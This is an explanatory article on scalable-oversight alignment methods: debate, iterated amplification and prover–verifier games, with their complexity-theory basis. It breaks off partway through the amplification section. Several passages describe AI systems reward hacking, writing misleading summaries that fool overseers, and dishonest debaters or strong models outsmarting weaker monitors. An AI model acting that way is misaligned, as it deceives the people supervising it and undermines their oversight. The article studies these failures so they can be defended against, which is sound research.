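# Debate, iterated amplification and prover–verifier games: alignment methods from theory that are meant to strengthen as models improve

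## The bitter lesson and what it means for an alignment method to scale

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people want. Most alignment methods in use today came from machine learning, but researchers have also drawn on moral philosophy, economics, game theory and complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. Debate, iterated amplification and prover–verifier games are based wholly or partly on such outside ideas. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of a model. In prover–verifier games, one model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check. All three belong to scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard or too long to check directly.

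Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and reward), drew a "bitter lesson" from the history of AI that seems to count against borrowing ideas from other disciplines for alignment. If general methods that exploit computing power always end up beating methods built on human insight, such ideas may be wasted effort, helping for a few years and then getting in the way. How far this argument applies to alignment depends on what Sutton claimed and on what it means for an alignment method to scale, which is not as clear as it sounds.

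### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on his website, looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. He attributes this to the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding what people already know about the problem would be nearly the only way to improve a system. That assumption fails over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

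He gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, with the addition of self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods that did much more computation beat entries that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Early computer vision programs searched images for edges and cylinders, while modern neural networks have little built-in structure beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point.

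In these cases, Sutton finds that when researchers build their knowledge into a system, it helps at once, but later the gains flatten and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from search and learning, the two techniques that he thinks keep improving however much computation they are given.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning. On a smaller model, with 104 billion parameters, the researchers had needed a hand-designed reward to get well-structured answers and self-checking. At a trillion parameters they found the reward redundant, because the model developed the same habits without it. Two models from one developer are a small sample, but the result closely matches the pattern Sutton described.

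Sutton writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", although in practice they tend to, if only because time spent on one is time not spent on the other. He doesn't claim that making existing systems larger is enough. That "Scale Is All You Need" is a popular belief that grew up around the essay, and *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) attributes it to a misinterpretation, either by Sutton or by his readers. People still had to invent methods such as tree search and self-play. Sutton wants people to build in methods like these, which can discover things, and to leave out what people have already discovered.

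CeSIA's *Scaling*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, makes a similar distinction. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is sophisticated engineering, but it contains no particular knowledge of language. It is a general mechanism for learning patterns, and it becomes more powerful with more data and computation. On this reading, the lesson warns against engineering that encodes knowledge of a domain, such as hand-made features and rules, but not against engineering that makes better use of computation. The discipline an idea came from doesn't determine which kind it is.

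Sutton also does not discuss alignment. Each of his four cases has a measure of success that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether the program wins the game or transcribes the sentence correctly. In alignment, finding a trustworthy measure of success is a large part of the problem.

### Imported methods and scalable methods

Even so, a reader of the essay might divide alignment methods into imported methods, whose central idea comes from a discipline other than machine learning, and methods that improve as models and computing power grow. The reader might naturally suspect that hardly any method belongs to both groups.

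Some imports deserve the suspicion. Suppose a moral philosopher writes two hundred rules for a household assistant ("do not reveal a guest's medical condition"), and programmers turn them into a filter that blocks any output matching a forbidden pattern. The filter protects no better with a strong model than with a weak one. If anything it protects less, since a more capable model gets into situations the philosopher did not foresee and has more ways of doing a forbidden thing under a permitted description. Like a knowledge-based chess program, the filter improves only when people write more rules.

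The verdict changes, however, if the model itself interprets the rules. In *The Sweet Lesson*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jesse Hoogland (2025), who directs the research organisation Timaeus, infers from Sutton's essay that a safety method should turn additional compute into additional safety. He counts deliberative alignment among the lines of research that aim at this. In that method, a model reasons step by step about a written specification before it answers, so its reading of the rules can improve while the rules stay the same. He also lists debate, arguing that a longer and deeper debate should give people more confidence that they are encouraging honesty.

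Hoogland also gives theory a role, and credits the idea to a talk by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. Theory should work out what a method tends towards when computation and data are plentiful, and experiments should check whether the conditions the theory requires seem to hold in practice. If a method is going to get a great deal of computation, it is important to know that what it tends towards is safe.

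Methods from machine learning can scale as badly as a list of rules. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, gives an example in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*. Engineers can train a car to drive by having it copy an expert. But an expert takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, and the car learns that delay too. However much the learning improves, the car never drives much better than a person, and systems trained in other ways outperform it.

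Christiano calls a technique scalable if it will continue to work, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He adds that this means little without specifying what kind of progress the technique must keep working through, such as faster computers or better optimisation, and how much extra work people may put in along the way. A technique could still count as scalable if it made future systems one per cent harder to deploy, but not if it depended on future researchers having insights that nobody has had yet.

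The two camps therefore overlap at least in principle, and some researchers are relying heavily on that overlap. In June 2026 Irving and others from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus launched Resolution, a nonprofit whose planned areas of work include complexity theory, learning theory and game theory. One of its aims is to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training procedure converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour given enough training time and data. The founders expect any such proof to depend on assumptions about the training process rather than to hold for neural networks as such, and they concede that all of their bets could fail. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the initial funding at $108 million, with another $52 million dependent on hiring and compute needs.

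### Three things that scaling can mean

People who say that an alignment method scales may mean any of three properties. *Scaling with compute* means that the method's results improve with more computation. *Reach* is how hard a question the method can supervise with a fixed amount of human work. *Reliability* is how often the method's verdict is right, especially as the supervised model grows stronger. A method can easily have one of these properties without the others, as a small example shows.

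Suppose a manager has one hour to decide whether a model has correctly answered a question about a thousand-page contract. The firm's lawyers have already answered two hundred questions about the contract, and the manager compares the model's answer with theirs. This method is reliable because, if the lawyers did their work properly, the verdict is right however clever the model is. But it covers only those two hundred questions, and no amount of computation will extend it to others.

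Suppose instead that the model writes a one-page summary and the manager judges the answer by the summary. This extends the manager's reach, since the same hour now covers a contract of any length, but the judgment isn't reliable because the manager can't tell when the summary omits a clause. If training has rewarded the model for getting its answers accepted, a stronger model will write more convincing misleading summaries.

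Or the manager could put the question to many copies of a small checking model and go with the majority. If each copy is right 60% of the time and the copies err independently, the majority of eleven copies is right in about 75% of cases, and the majority of a hundred and one in about 98%. Accuracy here improves with compute alone. But on a harder question, where each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a hundred and one copies is right in about 2% of cases. The extra computation has made the verdict less accurate, and reach has not grown at all. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a misleading argument that works on one of them will probably work on the rest.

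The most widely used alignment technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shows a similar separation in practice. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This saves asking a person about every answer, but the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) stresses. If the reward model overrates some feature of answers, the language model can learn to exaggerate that feature, which raises its scores but makes its answers worse. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend.

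Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimised language models against the proxies. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, then declined. (KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ.) Past the peak, more optimisation raised the proxy score but made the answers worse. Larger language models performed better overall but showed very similar gaps between proxy and gold scores. Larger proxy reward models and more preference data reduced the problem.

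That last finding is encouraging, but it concerns only the reward model's mistakes, because the experiment treated the gold model as right by definition. A real human judge can be wrong, and a more capable model is more likely to find outputs that the judge wrongly approves. Christiano's example in the Arbital essay is a world-class party planner whose reward depends on a user who is less skilled at planning parties. The system has to produce a plan that looks good to the user, whether or not the party would be good. Predicting the user's approval more accurately doesn't help, because the approval itself is mistaken. Scalable oversight tries to improve the human judgement that the reward depends on.

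Scalable oversight does not necessarily scale with compute. One commenter under Hoogland's post asked what was new in it, given that people already speak of "scalable" alignment. The reply was that "scalable" in "scalable oversight" refers to extending human-level supervision to systems beyond human level, which need not be the same as reliably converting computation into alignment. Debate and iterated amplification often do both in practice, but the second remains "an implicit desideratum rather than an explicit constraint". The designers of scalable oversight still have to show that it scales with compute.

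*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) treats the chance of successful oversight as a function of both the overseer's capability and that of the system being overseen. Oversight can therefore become less reliable even if a method improves the overseer every year, because the system may improve faster.

One can also ask what it costs to keep reliability where it is. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a preprint by a single author, proposes to measure this separately for each kind of risk *r*. He writes the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target as

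$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r},$$

where *N* stands for the model's capability, for instance its number of parameters, and *a* is a constant. If the budget for safety grows in proportion to *N*, an exponent α below 1 means that the effort takes up a shrinking share of the budget. An exponent above 1 means that it eventually exceeds any such budget. When Canale reanalysed public data on a family of small text classifiers, he found that the computation needed to push the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as *N* to the power 0.60, so that a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, his own experiments left the matter undetermined. The exponent belongs to a particular combination of risk, method and test, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. His framework is useful here mainly because it blocks a quick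 inference: that a method improves with computation does not imply that it improves fast enough.

### Provers, oracles, equilibria and complexity classes

The theory behind debate and related methods takes most of its terms from complexity theory and game theory. A *prover* is a powerful but untrusted party that argues for an answer. A *verifier* is a weaker party that checks the argument. The relationship is roughly that between a large company's accountants and a tax inspector, who could not have compiled the accounts alone but can ask for the receipt behind any entry.

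The arrangement depends on checking being easier than finding, and researchers disagree about how far this will hold for AI. Noam Brown gave the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (2025) on behalf of a colleague, Stephen McAleer, who argued in his slides that small, trustworthy models will not be able to monitor large ones for long, because the large ones will outsmart them. Brown told the audience he did not necessarily agree. He called the worry valid but thought a weaker monitor might manage, since monitoring is the easier task.

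An *oracle* is something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The food critic is an oracle to the chef, who can ask which of two dishes is better but cannot look up the rule behind the answer. Theorists model human judgement this way because nobody has a formula for it. They can then assume in a proof that a person will answer a question, without assuming anything about how, and count the questions to measure human work.

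An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. If everybody drives on the left, no driver does better by switching to the right. Driving on the right is an equilibrium for the same reason. A game can therefore have several equilibria, so proving that a good one exists does not show that the players will reach it. The founders of Resolution say that debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them.

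Complexity theory sorts problems into classes, three of which matter for debate. *P* contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map is an example. A simple method takes about four times as long on a map with twice as many towns.

*NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check within that kind of limit. One example is deciding whether wedding guests can be seated at ten tables so that no two enemies share a table. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every guest list, but anyone can check a finished seating plan by walking round the tables. The plan is the kind of proof that a prover gives to a verifier.

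*PSPACE* is the set of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long the computation takes. A typical example is deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in a board game such as Hex, on a board of any size. A winning plan needs an answer to every reply the opponent might make, and ten possible replies at each of ten turns already give ten billion lines of play. A computer can check these lines one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, so the problem stays within the memory limit.

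Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that the three classes differ, although nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE. If they are right, a polynomial-time verifier who reads a single written proof can settle the wedding problem but not, in general, the game of Hex.

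## Debate: a borrowing from the theory of interactive proofs

A verifier who cannot read a complete winning plan for Hex can still learn who should win by watching two perfect players finish the game. If the player to move can force a win, they will, whatever the opponent does. The verifier only has to know the rules and recognise a finished chain of stones. Debate extends this idea to questions in general. Two strong players argue, and a weak judge decides from the single line of argument they produce. Complexity theorists had been studying such games for about forty years when AI researchers proposed training models to play them.

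### Alternating machines and refereed games

*Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981) described an imaginary computer that can branch in two ways. At an "existential" branch it accepts if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and at a "universal" branch it accepts only if all of them do. Nobody can build such a machine, but it is useful for classifying problems. A problem in NP, such as whether any seating plan works, needs only existential branches. Mixing the two kinds produces a game in which one player moves at the existential branches and an opponent moves at the universal ones. The machine accepts exactly when the first player can force a win.

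One of their results is that such a machine, running for polynomial time, decides exactly the problems in PSPACE. One part of the proof is the memory-saving search described for Hex. The other part is harder, because a computation with little memory can still run for an exponentially long time, and the proof has to fit it into a short game. Suppose Alice claims that a computation gets from state A to state B in 2<sup>30</sup> steps, about a billion. She names the state it reaches halfway. Bob picks the half he doubts, Alice names the midpoint of that half, and so on. After thirty rounds they are arguing about a single step, which anyone can check. If the whole claim is false, at least one half of it is false, so if Bob knows the truth, he can pick a false half every round and end at a false step.

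Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, credit this work with characterising PSPACE by two-person games of perfect information, where both players see everything. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagined the referee as a voter too busy to catch more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can read a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate and still identify the winner with high probability. Such voters can again settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

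In a refereed game, the referee can also send private messages to two competing provers and hide information from them. Feige and Kilian (1997) studied the power of such games in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, they showed that games where the provers each send one message simultaneously decide exactly PSPACE. With polynomially many turns, a referee can decide everything in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. If the referee's coin tosses are public rather than secret, the games decide only PSPACE, according to *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue of complexity classes.

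### The debate protocol

In *AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned a public game of this kind into a method for training AI systems. They found debate while trying to understand iterated amplification, not by working through the literature on refereed games, and their main theorem relies on a standard textbook result. But the reason they give for expecting debate to work comes from complexity theory, so at least the method's justification is borrowed.

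The basic protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who made the most useful true statement.
5. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so neither gains by helping the other.

One model can play both sides, as in the self-play that produced strong Go programs. After training, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer without running a debate. If people don't have time to judge every training debate, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts, much as a reward model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

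Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali, which sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full case for either destination would be a large tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows just one path through it and leaves out points such as Bali's beaches and the temperature in Alaska. A debater who abandons that path concedes. If Alice switched to Hawaii, for example, she would be admitting that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

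A debater can win by refuting a single statement, even if the opponent's other statements stand, because otherwise the judge would have to weigh the entire tree of arguments. This is harsher than the rules of a debating society. But debaters don't have to defend an assigned side, as competitive debaters often do. They may also say that a question is too hard to answer, if they can defend that claim when the opponent attacks it.

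Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater trained to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold only for some questions and judges. Their theorem describes an idealised setting in which it always holds.

### Why debate decides exactly PSPACE

For the theorem, they replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and says yes or no. They place no limit on the debaters' computation. The range of questions the judge can settle then depends on how many statements the debaters may make:

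| Statements | What the verdict settles | Complexity class | Comparable form of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Whether the judge, working alone, says yes | P | Supervised learning |
| One | Whether some statement by Alice convinces the judge | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | Whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Σ₂P, one level above NP | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | Whether Alice can force a win | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

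The last row follows from a standard way of writing PSPACE problems, as *quantified Boolean formulas*. Such a formula makes a statement about variables that can be 0 or 1, and introduces each with ∃ ("there exists") or ∀ ("for all"). For example, ∀y∃x (x ≠ y) is true, because whichever value y takes, x can take the other. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃x∀y (x ≠ y), which is false because no single x differs from both values of y. The order of the quantifiers matters for the same reason that it matters who moves first in a game.

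Every problem in PSPACE can take the form of a question about whether some formula of this kind is true:

$$\exists x_1 \forall y_1 \exists x_2 \forall y_2 \cdots \exists x_n \forall y_n\; \varphi(x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_n, y_n).$$

Here φ is a formula without quantifiers, and anyone who knows the values of all the variables can evaluate it quickly. In the debate version, Alice claims that the whole formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. Alice chooses the value of each "exists" variable and Bob the value of each "for all" variable, in the order written. Alice wins if φ is true for the chosen values.

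If the whole formula is true, Alice has a winning strategy, because the quantifiers mean that she has a first choice for which, whatever Bob replies, she has a second choice, and so on until φ is true. If the formula is false, Bob has a winning strategy by the same reasoning. So when both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is correct.

The judge checks only one assignment, whether the formula has 20 variables and 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible assignments or 40 variables and about a trillion. That check is conclusive if the players are perfect, because Bob would have avoided an assignment that makes φ true if he could. If the players are weak, it proves nothing, since φ might come out true only because Bob blundered.

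Debate cannot decide anything outside PSPACE either. If a debate has polynomially many short moves and a polynomial-time judge, an ordinary computer can work out who wins with the same search it would use for Hex. So DEBATE = PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues also show how a debate could settle how many primes there are below some large number. There are 172 below 1,024. Suppose Alice claims 173. Bob asks how many of these are below 512, where the true figure is 97. If she says 97, she is committed to 76 in the upper half, which has only 75. If she says 98, her count for the lower half is wrong. Bob picks the half with the false count and asks her to divide it again. After ten divisions the range contains one number, about which Alice has made a false claim, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Until then, the judge only has to check that her counts add up. Had Alice said 172 and answered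 truthfully from then on, Bob would have had no false count to pick.

Halving works less well when Alice is simulating a process with random steps. She can choose outcomes that are each plausible but together lead to an extremely improbable result, and Bob will find no single step to object to. The simple protocol fails in this case, and Irving and his co-authors left finding a natural replacement as an open problem.

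Irving, Christiano and Amodei call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and do not expect any practical model to solve every problem in PSPACE. They infer from it that, at least in principle, what people can supervise would be limited by the strength of the debaters and how well researchers can train them, rather than by the judge's weakness.

### The pixel experiment of 2018

Language models at the time were too poor at open-ended dialogue to test this in words, so Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. As the judge, they trained a neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-zero pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

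Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge and could not lie about them. A search program, not a trained model, chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations. It had full access to the judge network, so play was probably close to optimal.

When the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest debater won 88.9% of six-pixel games and 85.2% of four-pixel games. In a second version, any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, who could therefore switch to a different false digit during the game. The honest debater then won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games. In the four-pixel game, debate without commitment improved on the judge's unaided accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, and making the liar commit added another 25.5.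 Once the liar has named a digit, the honest debater can look for pixels that count against that digit.

Most of the successful lies involved eights and nines. A debater could fairly easily pass off a five as an eight or a four as a nine, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only non-zero pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't refute a false claim of an eight by pointing to a blank spot where an eight would have ink. A debate, it seems, can reach the wrong answer even when the honest side plays well, if the rules exclude the evidence it needs.

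The experiment matched the theory's assumptions unusually closely because the judge was fixed and the debaters searched hard for the best move. It therefore gave some evidence that honesty has an advantage under near-optimal play, but none about whether training would produce such play. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could see more. The researchers also built a website where people could play a similar game about photographs of cats and dogs, arguing in ordinary language and revealing one pixel each. They reported that lying was extremely difficult for players who knew the game, but this was based only on informal play. Formal experiments on debates between language models came later.

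### Why a single prover is not enough

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier who can toss coins questions a single untrusted prover. According to the theorem IP = PSPACE, such a verifier can decide every problem in PSPACE with only a small chance of error. Interactive proofs therefore seem simpler than debate, and training two debaters looks unnecessary if one prover is enough.

Scott Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that when OpenAI recruited him in 2022, its alignment team was most excited about this direction. The team wanted to know whether it could use IP = PSPACE and related theorems to work out how a weak but trustworthy verifier might force a powerful AI to answer truthfully.

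The difficulty lies in the theorem's proof, which begins by turning logic into arithmetic. It replaces "x and y" with the product *xy*, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). These expressions give the same results as the logical ones when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, but they can also be calculated for other numbers. The proof uses numbers from a *finite field*, a finite set in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. One example is arithmetic modulo 11, where numbers wrap round at 11 like hours on a clock. If *x* is 5 and *y* is 7, "x and y" becomes 35, which is 2 modulo 11, and "x or y" becomes −23, which is 10 modulo 11.

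This helps because two different polynomials of degree at most 10 can agree at no more than ten points. Suppose a prover gives the verifier a false polynomial of that degree, over a field with about a million elements. If the verifier checks its value at a random point, the probability of missing the error is at most about one in 100,000. The random check replaces Bob, whose role in the debate was to find a place where Alice's claim is false.

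Now suppose the formula contains a question for a person, such as whether Maria would consider a piece of advice honest. A computer can encode any advice as a string of 0s and 1s, and Maria can give her opinion on it. But the proof requires her opinion on a string whose first bit is 5 and whose second bit is 7. She can't give one, because no advice corresponds to that string.

The verifier also can't make up the missing answers. The check works only if the new and old answers together fit a low-degree polynomial, and nobody has a formula for Maria's judgement that would produce one. Theorists make this obstacle precise by modelling the unknown judgement as a random oracle that both prover and verifier can consult. Relative to such an oracle, with probability one, interactive proofs with a single prover no longer cover all of PSPACE.

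DEBATE = PSPACE does not have this problem. The formula φ may call the oracle any number of times, because the judge evaluates φ only once, after the debaters have set every variable to 0 or 1, so Maria is only asked questions she can answer. A theorem *relativises* if it stays true when every party is given access to the same oracle. Irving, who treats human judges as oracles, proposes as a heuristic that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is the theoretical reason for having a second debater, who replaces the random check over a finite field.

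The heuristic also rules out some of the stronger results about competing provers. The proof that refereed games can decide everything in EXP uses the same conversion to arithmetic, and *Class Description* records the equality with EXP as holding only without an oracle. The result about a voter who samples a constant number of bits also depends on this kind of mathematics, because in the proof by Condon and colleagues the candidates write their speeches in a code built from polynomials.

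The rule has exceptions. Single-prover methods can still be used when the verifier is a program that people can inspect, as in some systems that prove their own answers correct. A result can also relativise without being useful. Giving everyone the same oracle captures the opacity of human judgement, but not the possibility that debaters cannot explain, or even verify, some of what they believe.

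Aaronson has a more basic objection to borrowing such theorems. They apply to mathematical statements whose truth is in question, and he suspects that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" is most of the problem. Treating the human judge as an oracle answers part of this objection, but it also weakens the guarantee, because optimal debate gives the answer that follows from that person's judgements, and the answer may be wrong if the judgements are.

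### Cross-examination

Debate can go beyond PSPACE if the debaters can question each other. Beth Barnes and Christiano proposed this in 2020 and called it *cross-examination*. One debater may question several copies of the other, and no copy sees the others' answers.

In an ordinary debate, a liar can adapt each answer to what has already come up, as the uncommitted liar did in the pixel game. Separate copies of the debater cannot do this, so their answers will agree only if they all work from the same story, and the debater must in effect have settled on the whole of it beforehand. The story can be far too long for anybody to read, but the opponent looks for an inconsistency and the judge sees only the few answers that reveal it.

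In theory, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, which is like NP except that the proofs may be exponentially long. Two provers who cooperate but cannot communicate with each other can also convince a verifier of anything in NEXP, but the proof of that result again uses finite fields and does not relativise. The result for cross-examination, where the debaters compete, still holds when the judge is an oracle.

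UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists cross-examination among several variants of debate and describes each as insufficient in some way. One limit of the NEXP result is that no real model could prepare an exponentially long story. Cross-examination is still useful on a smaller scale, for reducing how much a judge has to read.

### How much the judge has to read

Knowing that a judge runs in polynomial time gives little idea of how long a person would need, because reading a transcript of thousands of pages several times would still take only polynomial time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter measure. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly under the best possible protocol. Bits read from the original input and from the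 transcript both count, but the debaters may write as much as they like.

The main example concerns Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one, and its size *s* is the number of gates. For a question that such a circuit can answer, the judge needs to read at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. A circuit with 2<sup>30</sup> gates, more than a billion, therefore needs at most 33. For one a thousand times larger the figure is about 43.

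In the proof, Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0, and Bob claims that it outputs 1. Alice first writes down the output she claims for every gate. Bob then points to one gate. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits because there are *s* gates. The judge also reads three more bits, which are the output Alice wrote for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the output does not follow from the inputs, or if he pointed to the final gate and Alice wrote 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins.

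For example, take a small circuit that computes (a and b) or (c and d), where a, b and d are 1 and c is 0. The first "and" gate gives 1, the second gives 0, and the final "or" gate gives 1, so Alice's claim that the output is 0 is false. If she writes the correct values for the first two gates and 0 for the last, Bob points to the last gate, because "1 or 0" is not 0. If she also writes 0 for the first gate to make the last one consistent, Bob points to the first gate, whose inputs are both 1.

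The same is true of a circuit of any size. Alice can move the error to an earlier gate, but if every gate followed correctly from its inputs, back to the original data, the final output would be right. A false claim therefore always leaves at least one incorrect gate for Bob to find. If Alice's claim is true, she writes the real values and Bob has no error to point to.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors then apply the same trick to the judge. Suppose a circuit with *m* gates can work out a debate's verdict from the transcript. Alice writes out the judge's calculation gate by gate, and Bob points to a mistake in it, so the judge needs to read only log₂ *m* + 3 bits instead of doing the whole calculation. Since a polynomial-time judge needs only polynomially many gates, the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, *n*. The researchers also prove the converse,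 so debates with this little reading decide exactly the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the input. In principle, a judge who reads a few dozen bits can settle any question that a judge who reads the whole transcript can.

There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, has fewer than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> possible places to look. If the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must be able to reach every one of them, so ℓ must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting the judge toss coins lowers this minimum by at most three bits. This doesn't contradict the earlier result about a voter who reads only a constant number of bits, because Condon and colleagues did not count the bits the voter reads from the original input.

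For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their conclusion that around 20 bits are enough for an input of this length, however complex the problem, which is more than their theorems show. If the judge's calculation needed *n*<sup>3</sup> gates, their method would require the judge to read about 63 bits. That is still very little, so the overstatement makes little practical difference.

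More importantly, Alice can write out the judge's calculation only if she knows what it is. She can look it up if the judge is a program, but a human judge has no published circuit. The paper accordingly lists opaque judges and questions about human values among its open problems. One could perhaps treat a question to a person as a special kind of gate. If Bob pointed to that gate, the person would have to read more than three bits, but would still answer only one question. It is unknown how many such questions a debate would need.

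Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small inference full of technical terms. The judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing what the terms mean. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do this reliably when one debater is trying to get a mistake past them.

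### What grows and what stays fixed

As debaters improve, the judge can settle harder questions without more time, more ability or more statements in the debate. Go is the clearest example. The rules for scoring a finished game are the same for beginners and the best programs, so an amateur who can apply them can tell which of two superhuman players has won.

Reliability is less certain, because it depends partly on the judge, who does not improve. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that above some level of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters matters, but they don't know whether people are above that level. People tend to reject a sound argument when they dislike its conclusion, and strong debaters would presumably learn to use this tendency. That would help the honest side if biases are easier to weaken than to strengthen, and hurt it otherwise.

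The theorem also assumes that both debaters play perfectly. Equal strength, which self-play can provide by using one model for both sides, is not enough. A debate with a hundred moves and two options at each has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible games, and a perfect player may in the worst case have to search an enormous number of them, which no model can do. Progress in AI brings debaters closer to perfect play on some questions, but the theorem does not cover debaters who play less than perfectly.

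This is a serious gap, since a debater with limited computation may be right and still be unable to show it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework may require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can run exponentially many. These protocols also work for systems that behave randomly. The 2026 result on reading time again assumes debaters with unlimited computation, and nobody has yet shown whether the judge could read so few bits without that assumption.

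## Iterated amplification: a stronger overseer built from copies of the model

Iterated amplification gives the judge more help, whereas debate leaves the judge as weak as before. Someone who could not compare two designs for a city's transport system on their own might manage it with assistants who estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks. Copies of a model can act as these assistants. The answers that the person and the copies reach together can then train a better model, and copies of that model make better assistants.

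### The loop

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the method for a person H, a model X and a broad collection of questions:

1. H takes a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H asks more of them, up to a fixed number, and can use the earlier answers in choosing the next.
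3. H combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on many such pairs of questions and final answers, and learns to give the final answer directly.
5. H starts again with the improved X.

Steps 1 to 3 are the amplification, and step 4 is the distillation.

One of their test problems shows how the loop builds on itself. There are 64 towns, each with a single signpost pointing to some town, and no two signposts point to the same one. The task is to find where a traveller ends up after following a given number of signposts, such as 13. H knows how to halve the journey, so H asks X where six steps lead, then where six more lead from there, and finally reads one signpost. At the start X answers at random, so H can solve only journeys of two or three steps, by reading the signposts. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X to answer questions about four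 to seven steps, X learns those too, and after three more doublings X can handle any journey of up to 63 steps.

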